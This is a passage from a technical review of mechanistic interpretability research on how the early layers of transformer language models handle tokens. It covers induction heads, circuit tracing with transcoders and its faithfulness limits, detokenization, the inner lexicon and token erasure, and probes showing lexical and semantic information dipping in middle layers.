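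Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they checked the eigenvalues of the matching matrix and of the OV matrix, and every induction head had strongly positive values for both. They considered whether this was circular, because they had picked these heads for their strong connection to a first-layer head, but a strong connection could just as well have made a head avoid matching tokens. Second, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still found the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Since random tokens form no words or phrases, the mechanism can't rely on knowing which tokens normally go together.

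The same mechanism can still help predict words that are split into several tokens. Elhage and colleagues point to how induction heads behave on the tokens of "Dursley" and "Potters" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Once a split name has appeared, an induction head can help predict its tokens the next time. This requires only a record of which token came before which, not a representation of the whole name.

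### Dependence between layers

The two-layer result shows that an induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head it relies on. In a 50-layer model, the previous-token head could be in layer 2 and the induction head in layer 30, or they could be in layers 20 and 21. "Early" here means only "earlier than the component that uses its output". The argument doesn't require the early component to process words, and the previous-token head doesn't do so in any strong sense. It copies each token's identity to the next position, whether or not the two tokens belong to the same word.

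The result also shows that an early component is easy to underrate. Elhage and colleagues measured how much the single-head paths reduced the loss and concluded that the second-layer heads deserved more study than the first-layer ones. But their method held the attention patterns fixed. The previous-token head had helped determine where the induction heads attended, and the measurement attributed that benefit to the second layer.

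Because of the software bug mentioned earlier, the original diagram of connections between heads understated this dependence. It showed only one first-layer head feeding the second layer to any significant degree, which suggested that the other heads worked almost entirely alone. In a correction added in 2023, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, traced the error to a shortcut in the group's software. For two matrices $A$ and $B$, the products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace, and the software treated their overall size $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ as if it were the same too. It isn't. With

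$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

the trace is 0 for both products, but $AB$ has size 1 and $BA$ has size 0. By accident, the faulty calculation responded strongly to the particular connection that an induction head needs and filtered out others. The extra connections in the corrected diagram make the dependence between the layers richer than the 2021 text suggests, though they add no evidence about words.

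### One remark about early neurons

In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues say almost nothing else about early layers in larger models. In an appendix on MLPs, they report finding neurons hard to interpret, except those at about 5% depth, which "often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings". That depth is about the fifth layer of a 96-layer model and falls within the first layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small.

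The remark comes without an experiment, a count of neurons or a named model. It also fits more than one view of the early layers. A neuron that responds to a short phrase must have access to several tokens, as expected on the word-building view. But a neuron that responds to different phrases with similar meanings does more than join tokens, because its response can't depend on the exact wording.

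Six months later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explicitly divided the layers into early, middle and late in *Softmax Linear Units*. They inspected neurons in models with a modified MLP and called the layout "very preliminary". They also wrote that they had made almost no progress with early-layer neurons in ordinary models, despite considerable effort. This fits poorly with the 2021 remark and is a reason not to rely much on it.

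Even so, the 2021 algebra does show how an early layer *could* join the pieces of a word. If we leave out normalization and constant terms, the input to the first layer's neurons is

$$t_iW_EW_{in} + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{h}\,t_jW_EW_{OV}^{h}W_{in}.$$

Suppose a neuron becomes active when its input exceeds 1. At "arian", that token directly contributes 0.6. A head attends to "Libert" with weight 0.9, and the weight from "Libert" through this head to the neuron is 0.8, which adds 0.72. The total is 1.32, so the neuron becomes active. If "arian" instead follows a token with no connection to the neuron, the input is only 0.6 and the neuron stays inactive. With these invented numbers, the neuron detects the split word "Libertarian". Whether trained models contain many such neurons is an empirical question.

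The formula also suggests that models may seem to deal with tokens at both ends and with abstractions in the middle partly because tokens are easiest to read off at the ends. Researchers can use the weights to list the tokens that excite each neuron in the first layer. They can also list the tokens whose scores each neuron in the last layer raises, because its output goes straight to the unembedding. They can't make either list for the neurons in between, because those have MLPs both before and after them.

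### How far small models can take the argument

Elhage and colleagues call the omission of MLPs a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They expect that studying attention alone will explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLPs. Their main equations also leave out layer normalization and bias terms, though the bias terms are easy to restore.

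The most important limit here is the number of layers. A two-layer model has a first layer and a last layer but no middle, so it can't reveal a division into three stages. Elhage and colleagues don't try to apply their methods to larger models in the 2021 paper. They do report that large models form many induction heads, again by combining them with previous-token heads, but defer the evidence to a later paper. In models slightly larger than the ones they analysed, they also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Both observations suggest that some of the mechanisms also occur in larger models, but don't show which layers of a large model use them.

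### Circuit tracing: adding the MLPs

Tracing paths through an MLP requires dealing with its nonlinear function. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does this with transcoders, which are networks trained to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input. A transcoder has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but a penalty in training keeps most of them inactive at any moment. Researchers call these units features and label them by looking at the texts that activate them. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoder features were about as interpretable as those of the leading alternative, or more so.

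Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a whole model at once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{l}$ is the stream at layer $l$, the features there have activations

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(x^{l}W_{enc}^{l}),$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The replacement for the MLP output at layer $l$ is then a sum over the features of this and all earlier layers:

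$$\hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{l'\le l}a^{l'}W_{dec}^{\,l'\to l}.$$

To explain a prediction on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its replacement, so that no error accumulates. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at the values they had on that prompt. The result, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) puts it in its account of the method, behaves identically to the original model but only on the given input. Before the threshold, the input to any feature $t$ is now a plain sum over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms $s$:

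$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum of all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$ along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads. This is the 2021 path expansion with sparse features in place of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues credit the earlier paper with the frozen attention patterns and the idea of extending them to MLPs. They draw the sum as a graph and keep only the parts that most influence the prediction.

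In one example, an 18-layer model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to features that promote the right initial letters, which led to features that promote "DAG". The "Analytics" features acted mostly through output features in layer 13 and beyond. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a word, the features for its initial became weaker, which is what the graph implied.

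Across prompts, features for specific tokens or groups of related tokens were common in early layers, more abstract features in the middle, and features that promote specific output tokens in late layers. In the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature in the second layer (numbered layer 1, the first with an MLP) already responded to the two-token name "Michael Jordan". This is stronger evidence than anything in the 2021 paper that early layers join the tokens of a name. But people labelled these features by hand, and the features come from a replacement for the model's own MLPs.

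### Doubts about the replacement

A replacement model can match the original's output while computing it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different methods. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

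Their tests gave mixed results. When they ran the largest replacement for the 18-layer model without error correction, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts on which the original was right but not very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Changes to the replacement and to the original had similar effects one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the effects diverged over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a step between neighbouring layers than for a long chain from an early feature to the output.

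Other groups have reproduced the basic method. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, meaning that about four fifths of the traced influence from input to output runs through features rather than error terms. But high scores on such measures don't guarantee that the method has found the right mechanism. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year. Goodfire found features that favour large numbers, but the most influential one for the answer "18" also promoted 62, an earlier year, when the starting year was 90. The feature responds to sensible texts, so the mismatch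 may arise because Goodfire measured its effect in isolation.

Freezing attention causes a different failure. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph showed that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally" as the next word, but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. The 2021 analysis does explain that step, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result could be seen as a regression. If an early layer matters because it affects where later heads attend, a graph of this kind will omit that contribution.

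The cross-layer design can also make computation appear to happen earlier than it does. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues consider this useful when layers only repeat or strengthen a feature. But they note that the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph lost this interaction.

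*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a hand-built network whose mechanism is known. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and computes whether both $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without activating any second-layer features, because it had learned a lookup table in the first layer that wrote the final answer directly. The training penalty favors this shortcut because letting an active feature write to one more layer adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there.

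When the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, nearly all of the traced contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers. When they used separate transcoders, the contribution was spread fairly evenly across all the layers. Nobody knows the model's true mechanism on those prompts, so the comparison can't show which result is right. A feature for "Michael Jordan" in the second layer is therefore good evidence that the two tokens can be combined there, but much weaker evidence that the model has finished recognising the name by that point.

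## The view that early layers turn tokens into words

If early layers exist to undo the tokenizer's work, one would expect a feature for "Michael Jordan" in the second layer. The argument for this view starts with how arbitrary tokens are. Llama 2's tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it cuts "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) compares such words to the idiom "break a leg". Nobody could work out what "patrolling" means from "pat" and "rolling", so a model that handles the word correctly must have stored its meaning somewhere.

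Joining the pieces early would also reduce duplication. If early layers turn "Hawaii" and "hawaii" into similar vectors, later layers need to store each fact about the islands only once. On this view, a model has a second vocabulary of words, names and fixed phrases, much larger than the tokenizer's. Feucht and colleagues call it an implicit vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues call it an inner lexicon. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* makes detokenization the first of four stages that a model goes through.

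The view makes testable predictions. In the first few layers, attention should go mostly to nearby tokens, especially other pieces of the same word. By some specific layer, well before the output, the vector at a word's last token should represent the whole word. Disrupting the early layers should damage these whole-word vectors and any later computation that depends on them.

### "Trending" and three kinds of "die"

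The view goes back to *Softmax Linear Units*, in which Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP with one that makes neurons compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x).$$

This turns the values (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so the large values shrink by about half and the small ones almost vanish. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates an incentive during training to give each feature its own neuron.

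To check whether this worked, some of the researchers looked at neurons without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each and asked whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons passed, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In a 64-layer model the gain was much smaller, 42% against 33%.

In the altered models, Elhage and colleagues could finally interpret some early neurons. One responded to "ing" when it followed "Trend" to form "Trending". Three others responded to the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none responded to the English verb. Different neurons responded to the character "<" in Python code, in chat logs and in web markup. Elhage and colleagues called this "de-tokenization", meaning turning the tokenizer's artificial units into something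 more meaningful.

That description covers two different jobs. The "Trending" neuron joins the pieces of a word, while the "die" neurons do something closer to selecting a word's meaning, since "die" is already a single token. Telling Dutch from Afrikaans probably also takes more than one neighbouring token. So some of the observations that prompted the word-building view fit the rival view that early layers already use wider context.

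Elhage and colleagues called their picture of the layers "very preliminary", and they did not try to be systematic here or to compare the altered models with ordinary ones. A neuron's strongest activations show what it responds to when it is very active, but the researchers later added a warning that further experiments had made them doubt that these reveal much about its weaker activations. The "Trending" neuron, for example, could respond weakly to many other things. The 2022 examples therefore show that some early neurons detect split words, but not how many do so or whether ordinary models work the same way.

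### Many phrases on few neurons

In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* studied the question in ordinary models, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes, which read only a few neurons. A probe limited to one neuron identifies the neuron that best predicts a feature.

The researchers chose 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. They looked for neurons that responded to, for example, "social security" but not to "social" before a different word or "security" after a different word. For every compound, they found many individual neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly.

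On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Labelling this neuron by its strongest activations would have missed nearly everything else it does, a danger that Elhage and colleagues came to recognise in their own method.

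The model can still distinguish the phrases by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each contribute 1 for "social security" and for many other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their total is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase. In Pythia, adding up the activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed.

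Phrases are unusually well suited to superposition because exactly one of the billions of possible token pairs can end at any given position. The features for different pairs are therefore never active together, and the interference that usually limits superposition stays small.

The researchers also worked out that such neurons should have large input weights and a large negative bias, which is a constant added to the neuron's input. Suppose "social" and "security" each contribute 5 and the bias is −7. One word alone gives −2, which leaves the neuron almost inactive, while both together give 3. When the researchers measured this combination in all seven models, it was especially pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers.

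This is better evidence about early layers in general than the 21 compounds, because it covers every neuron. But it identifies only a style of coding, which features other than phrases could also produce. The probes also don't show that later layers use what these neurons detect. The study found neurons for broader properties too, such as whether a text is in French, mostly in the middle layers, as one would expect if the word-building view is right.

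### Detectors that push their own token out

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. Neurons in these models output zero unless their input is positive, so each can be recorded as on or off. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never switched on in over 20 million tokens of varied text. All the layers with many such "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network.

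Among the neurons that did switch on, Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors. A token detector had to switch on at least 95% of the time when one of a few particular tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, each usually responding to several forms of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Results for sequences of two and three tokens followed the same pattern, with more specialised neurons in larger models.

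To see what a detector writes, Voita and colleagues multiplied its output weights by the unembedding matrix. A detector for "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and lowered the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors wrote in a direction pointing away from the tokens that activated them. This resembles the deletion, or memory management, that the 2021 framework paper had proposed. Voita and colleagues believed they were the first to find components specialised for removal. But their calculation covers only the direct path from a neuron to the output, and doesn't show how much of the token's identity remains in the residual stream afterwards.

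These neurons partly support the word-building view, because a neuron that responds the same way to "school" and "School" is detecting a word more than a token. Two details fit the view less well. First, each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, mostly different from those covered by the layers below, for a total of more than 10,000, so the model does not finish processing its words at any single depth. Second, the neurons also promote likely next tokens, so even these early layers contribute to prediction as well as to recognising the input.

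### Whole words at the last token

The existence of neurons that respond to phrases doesn't show that the model forms a vector for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this more directly, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2-7B. They first tested whether the model's vectors distinguish words from nonsense, using 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two, three or four pieces, and nonwords made by shuffling those pieces. A piece that ended a real word, such as "ing", could appear only at the end of a nonword, so the position of a piece couldn't be used to tell the two apart.

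The classifier compared the vector at each sequence's last token with the four most similar vectors in its training set. In the first few layers it did little better than guessing. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 6 and reached 89% at layer 13. Its mistakes included classing "Unitarianism" as gibberish and "nonwith" as a word.

Kaplan and colleagues also checked whether the classifier was only detecting pieces that often occur together. They repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of longer words, where the pieces so far also belong together but the word isn't complete. Accuracy there reached only 61%, which suggests that the vector changes when the word is finished.

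Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether the vector of a word's last piece identifies the word. They took words that have their own token, split them artificially into two to five pieces, and gave the model the preceding 100 tokens as context. At every layer, they checked whether the last piece's vector was closest to the original word's entry in the input embedding table. They did the same for words with typos, which the tokenizer usually breaks into several pieces. Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no entry in the table, so for those they used their repetition test, in which the model has to write out the word from the vector alone.

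| Words tested in Llama 2-7B | Best layers | Recovered there | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, artificially split | 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typing error | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Words the tokenizer splits | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

Three other models, Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, showed similar trends. The typing errors are especially good evidence for an inner lexicon. The tokenizer splits the typo "develoment" into "de", "vel" and "oment", and no combination of these spells the intended word. To recover "development", the model has to use what it has learned about which words exist.

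Estimates differ on how early the model turns tokens into words. Layer 15 is nearly halfway through the network, while layers 5 to 7 are about a fifth of the way through. Part of the gap must come from the tests. The embedding-table lookup requires a vector to resemble one particular embedding more than any other, whereas the repetition test only requires the model to be able to use the vector. Busigin and Pinter traced the process by activation patching in twelve models and place it in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. That range can fairly be called early, but a word can become easier to read well after the model has put it together.

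It is also unclear why the model never managed to repeat 22.6% of the words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the inner lexicon may not contain them, but the test can fail for other reasons, for instance because a vector from a middle layer is too unlike a normal input.

### Where the pieces come together

Kaplan and colleagues then looked at how these vectors arise. In 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia, the last token attended strongly to the first in the early layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90%. It was stronger than the attention single-token words gave to the word before them in the second and third layers (numbered 1 and 2 in the paper), but weaker from the fourth layer to about the middle of the network.

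Kamoda and colleagues found signs of the same preference in GPT-2 Small without running the model at all. They expanded the first layer's attention scores into separate terms for tokens and positions. The term that depends only on the two tokens is

$$\frac{e_{t_i}W_{QK}\,e_{t_j}^{T}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the divisors from layer normalization. For the current token "iens", one head gave its highest score among all 50,257 tokens to " sap" and its second highest to "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the same head favoured " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Its scores also ranked common token pairs above rare ones across the vocabulary, with an average of 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The terms for position favoured nearby tokens.

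The first layer's weights thus direct more attention to tokens that are both close by and likely to belong together, as the word-building view predicts. However, a word with its own token has nothing to join, so the model should be able to turn off its attention to close neighbours. Kamoda and colleagues point out that the weights they studied don't explain how it could do this.

Attention can bring the pieces of a word together, and Kaplan and colleagues argue that the MLPs then retrieve the whole word from memory. In the experiment with typing errors, the intended word appeared in some MLP's output for 70% of words, usually a few layers before it appeared in the stream. They then split words such as "eating" into a stem and an ending, and removed only the MLP outputs that corresponded to the whole word, in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover from the stream fell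 from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had almost no effect.

That result partly follows from the design, because the researchers used the same lens to choose what to remove and to measure the effect of removing it. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing the model's answers. They split country names into pieces and asked the model for the capitals. It answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 74% when random MLP outputs were removed and 41% when the outputs for the country's name were removed. This shows that the model uses the outputs for the name, but it doesn't prove that they joined the pieces, since outputs that reinforce a country's name might help the model find the capital even when the name is a single token. Busigin and Pinter also dispute that the MLP looks words up in a memory, because the effect of its output changes smoothly as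 one scales that output up or down.

### What happens to the pieces

If the vector at "Wars" comes to represent the film series *Star Wars*, the model may no longer need a record of the two tokens that make up the name. Feucht and colleagues looked for signs of this in Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. For each layer, they trained linear probes to identify the current token, the three tokens before it and the one after it. They applied the probes to the names of people, places and works in prompts that the model completed correctly.

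At the last token of a name, the probes became much worse in the early layers at identifying both that token and the ones before it. They showed no such drop at other positions, including the earlier tokens of the same names. The same pattern appeared in more than 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, which suggests that models process a word like "northeastern" much as they process a name like "Eiffel Tower".

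Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a trace of the process that forms words. The information isn't necessarily lost. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the end of a split word from layers 5 to 7 of the same model, Llama 2-7B, and got the model to write out the original pieces 64% of the time. A vector that represents "northeastern" as a word can let the model reproduce its spelling, even if a linear probe can no longer find the piece "he" in it.

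If erasure marks the end of a word, one can use it to search for the words a model recognises. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, Feucht and colleagues define the score

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} \pm\,\delta(t,i)\Big).$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe reading position $t$ assigns to the correct token at position $t+i$. The sign is positive if that token is inside the sequence and negative if it comes before the sequence. A sequence therefore scores highly if the model erases information about the tokens inside it but not about those before it. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.58 and the fragment ", and fast whole" scored 0.02.

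The score works poorly as a way of listing a model's vocabulary. From 500 Wikipedia articles it produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2-7B, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. It found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and the others included phrases such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". Llama 3 has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, so it splits fewer words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its implicit vocabulary consists more of long expressions. There is no correct list to compare with, so it is hard to tell a surprising entry from an error. A row of 72 equals signs was among the ten highest-scoring sequences for Llama 2-7B. The average drop in the probes' accuracy is therefore much firmer evidence than the score for any particular sequence.

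### Words from single letters

In a harder test, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed multiple-choice questions one character at a time, without word boundaries, to three models that had not been trained on such input. The researchers counted one of the question's normal tokens as recovered at a layer if it was among the five closest matches for the vector at any position.

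Google's Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the tokens at its best layer, and most of them in early layers. Its accuracy on one set of science questions fell only from 96.8% to 93.3%. To test whether the model used the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the vectors at its letters, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers where words first became readable, but hardly at all when they started in late layers. The model also recovered fewer words when they blocked attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers.

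This supports the prediction that damage to early word-building harms later processing, but the comparison between models complicates it. On the same science questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. The number of words readable from a model's vectors therefore doesn't predict how much accuracy it loses.

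Timing may explain part of this. Llama-3.2-3B recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, and most of the rest in the middle and late layers. Removing words from the early layers onwards hurt its accuracy badly, while removing them only from the later layers made little difference. Words recovered in the later layers therefore seem to come too late to be useful. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery correlates with robustness within a model family, but they couldn't explain the differences between families.

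### Adding words to the vocabulary

If a model already forms a single vector for a word split into several tokens, it should be possible to give that word its own token. Text would then take fewer tokens and less compute to process. Adding the token also tests the view, because it will work only if a single vector can replace the pieces.

Kaplan and colleagues tried this with Llama 2-7B. For each split word, they found the earliest layer whose vector passed the repetition test. They then used a mapping fitted to words that already had tokens to convert that vector into an input embedding and an output embedding. Finally, they briefly trained a small correction, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with new tokens that started from the average of the pieces' embeddings.

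On English Wikipedia text, the original model predicted 52.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 51.9% when new tokens were built from the model's own word vectors and 47.3% when they were built from averages of the embeddings of each word's pieces. The gap between the two methods was much larger in Arabic, where the original model reached 53.5%, word vectors 53.2% and averages 21.1%. The word vectors evidently contain something that the embeddings of the pieces lack. Across three datasets, the number of tokens to process fell by 10.5% to 14.5%. The method leaves out any word that fails the repetition test, so these results apply only to words that models join successfully.

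Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, start from the same idea but don't look for the layer where a word forms. They adjust the new token's embedding until the vectors at the positions after it match those the model produces when it reads the pieces. On biomedical questions, eight models averaged 66.5% with their original tokens and 64.6% with new tokens trained this way. Using the average of the pieces' embeddings for each new token gave 60.8%, and random embeddings gave 57.5%. This confirms that the layers add information about a word that isn't in the embeddings of its pieces. Dobler and colleagues matched vectors in the last layer, so these figures can't show that the early layers add it.

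The savings matter most for languages that tokenizers split into very small pieces. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses about ten times as many tokens for text in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same text in English. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach of Kaplan and colleagues to fourteen languages and found that models also form vectors for parts of words before forming one for the whole word. For example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the first layer's vector at "ay", and the whole name from the fifth layer's vector at "la". Building a word therefore looks more like a series of merges than a single step.

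Their method, FragMend, adds these parts to the vocabulary as well as whole words. It produced two to three times as many new entries from only 1,000 training sequences. The same part can occur in many words, so there are several candidate vectors for its embedding. Without other refinements, using the vector from the earliest layer that passed the test scored four to five points higher than averaging all the vectors on reading questions in Gujarati, Odia and Burmese, but made no difference in Amharic.

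Mehta and colleagues also found that the method worked better for some languages than others. In languages with non-Latin scripts, embeddings built from the model's word vectors usually did better than averages of the pieces, sometimes by about 20 points. They did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, probably because its training data included too little of them for it to form good vectors. In languages with Latin scripts, simple averages did best, which differs from what Kaplan and colleagues found for English. Mehta and colleagues trained the new embeddings after adding them, so their starting values may have mattered less.

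## The view that word form matters at every depth

Measurements in newer models contradict, at least in part, all three predictions of the idea that once the early layers have joined a word's tokens, the model is finished with the word as a string and the layers above work on its meaning. If today's models worked this way, sentences with the same meaning would become more alike with depth whatever their wording, the identity of each token would fade, and the sense of each word would become steadily easier to read. Older research encouraged the idea. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, recall that studies of BERT, an earlier Google model that reads text in both directions, found surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

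### Sentences that share words

Rizwan and colleagues tested the effect of wording with triplets of sentences. One triplet starts with "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building." Its paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle." The distractor, "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building", keeps nearly all the words of the first sentence but changes the meaning.

At each layer they turned every sentence into a single vector, either by averaging the vectors at all its tokens or by taking the last one, and rescaled it to length 1. For a set $D$ of triplets with anchor $a$, paraphrase $p$ and distractor $d$, the success rate at layer $\ell$ is

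$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in D}\mathbb{I}\big[\text{dist}_\ell(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}_\ell(a,d),\ \text{dist}_\ell(p,d)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A triplet therefore succeeds only if the two sentences with the same meaning are the closest pair of the three. If the distances came in random order, a third of the triplets would succeed.

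Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 triplets of image captions from SugarCrepe++, like the one about the motorcycle, and 125,000 triplets of factual statements from CounterFact. In the CounterFact triplets, the distractor states the same kind of fact about someone or something else. They ran both sets through Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after training to follow instructions, and through two embedding models, which are trained to produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings.

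In Llama and Gemma, the success rate for averaged vectors often dipped around the middle of the network, then recovered and levelled off. For last-token vectors, it stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even they often failed on the captions. Instruction training made little difference in the first half of the network but helped in the second. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact. On the captions, they did well when the distractor changed the main object, but much worse when it changed only a colour, a size or a spatial relation.

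The test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of vocabulary. The motorcycle distractor shares the anchor's vocabulary, grammar and word order, while the paraphrase changes all three. A layer that represented sentence structure but not vocabulary could therefore also fail this triplet. The distractor is also close to the anchor in topic, so a vector that roughly summarised the scene would reasonably place the two near each other.

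Wording also affected what an edited model predicted. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the weights of Llama 3 8B, each meant to change one fact, and then prompted the model about other facts. Its top prediction changed on 56.6% of prompts that reused an edit's wording and 49.3% of prompts that avoided it. Shared wording made these side effects more common but did not account for most of them.

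None of this concerns how tokens are joined. The triplet test comes closest to "lexical" in the sense of keeping token identity, but it measures this indirectly, through whole sentences.

### The valley in the middle

Rizwan and colleagues measured token identity more directly with probes. At each layer they trained a linear map to turn the vector $h$ at a position into

$$z = Wh + b,$$

and took the token whose input embedding pointed most nearly in the direction of $z$ as the probe's answer. The probes were highly accurate in the earliest layers. They did worst in roughly the middle half of the network, partly recovered after that, and declined again near the output.

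The recovery is hard to reconcile with a steady shift from word form to meaning. Later layers must either write information about the token again or cancel something that had obscured it, and the probes can't show which. The dip probably differs from the erasure that Feucht and colleagues found, which starts much earlier and occurs only at the last token of a word or name.

The true depth of the dip is uncertain. Rizwan and colleagues typically used at most 3,000 training sequences of 50 tokens, or 150,000 examples, to fit a matrix with millions of entries. A larger training set or a nonlinear probe might recover more tokens from the middle layers.

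Meaning was hard to read in much the same layers. On standard tasks for text embeddings, such as classifying texts, retrieving documents and judging similarity, performance improved from the early layers towards the middle, fell, and recovered near the top. Rizwan and colleagues place this dip at 40% to 60% of the network's depth. It didn't appear in every task. Performance on reranking search results was nearly constant across layers, and clustering improved unevenly with depth.

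They also trained probes to identify word senses in Gemma 3 12B, choosing among the 1,000 most frequent senses in a hand-labelled corpus. Accuracy again dipped in the middle layers and partly recovered, and the later layers did no better than the early ones. This is the part of the study that bears on how the model selects a word's meaning, and it gives no sign that this happens only in the upper layers.

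Oddly, shared wording distorted comparisons between sentence vectors most in the same region where individual tokens were hardest to read. The two findings are compatible because the distance between averaged vectors reflects everything the sentences share, including their structure, while a probe has to identify one token from the entire vocabulary. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model is re-encoding its input there, though their probes can't confirm it.

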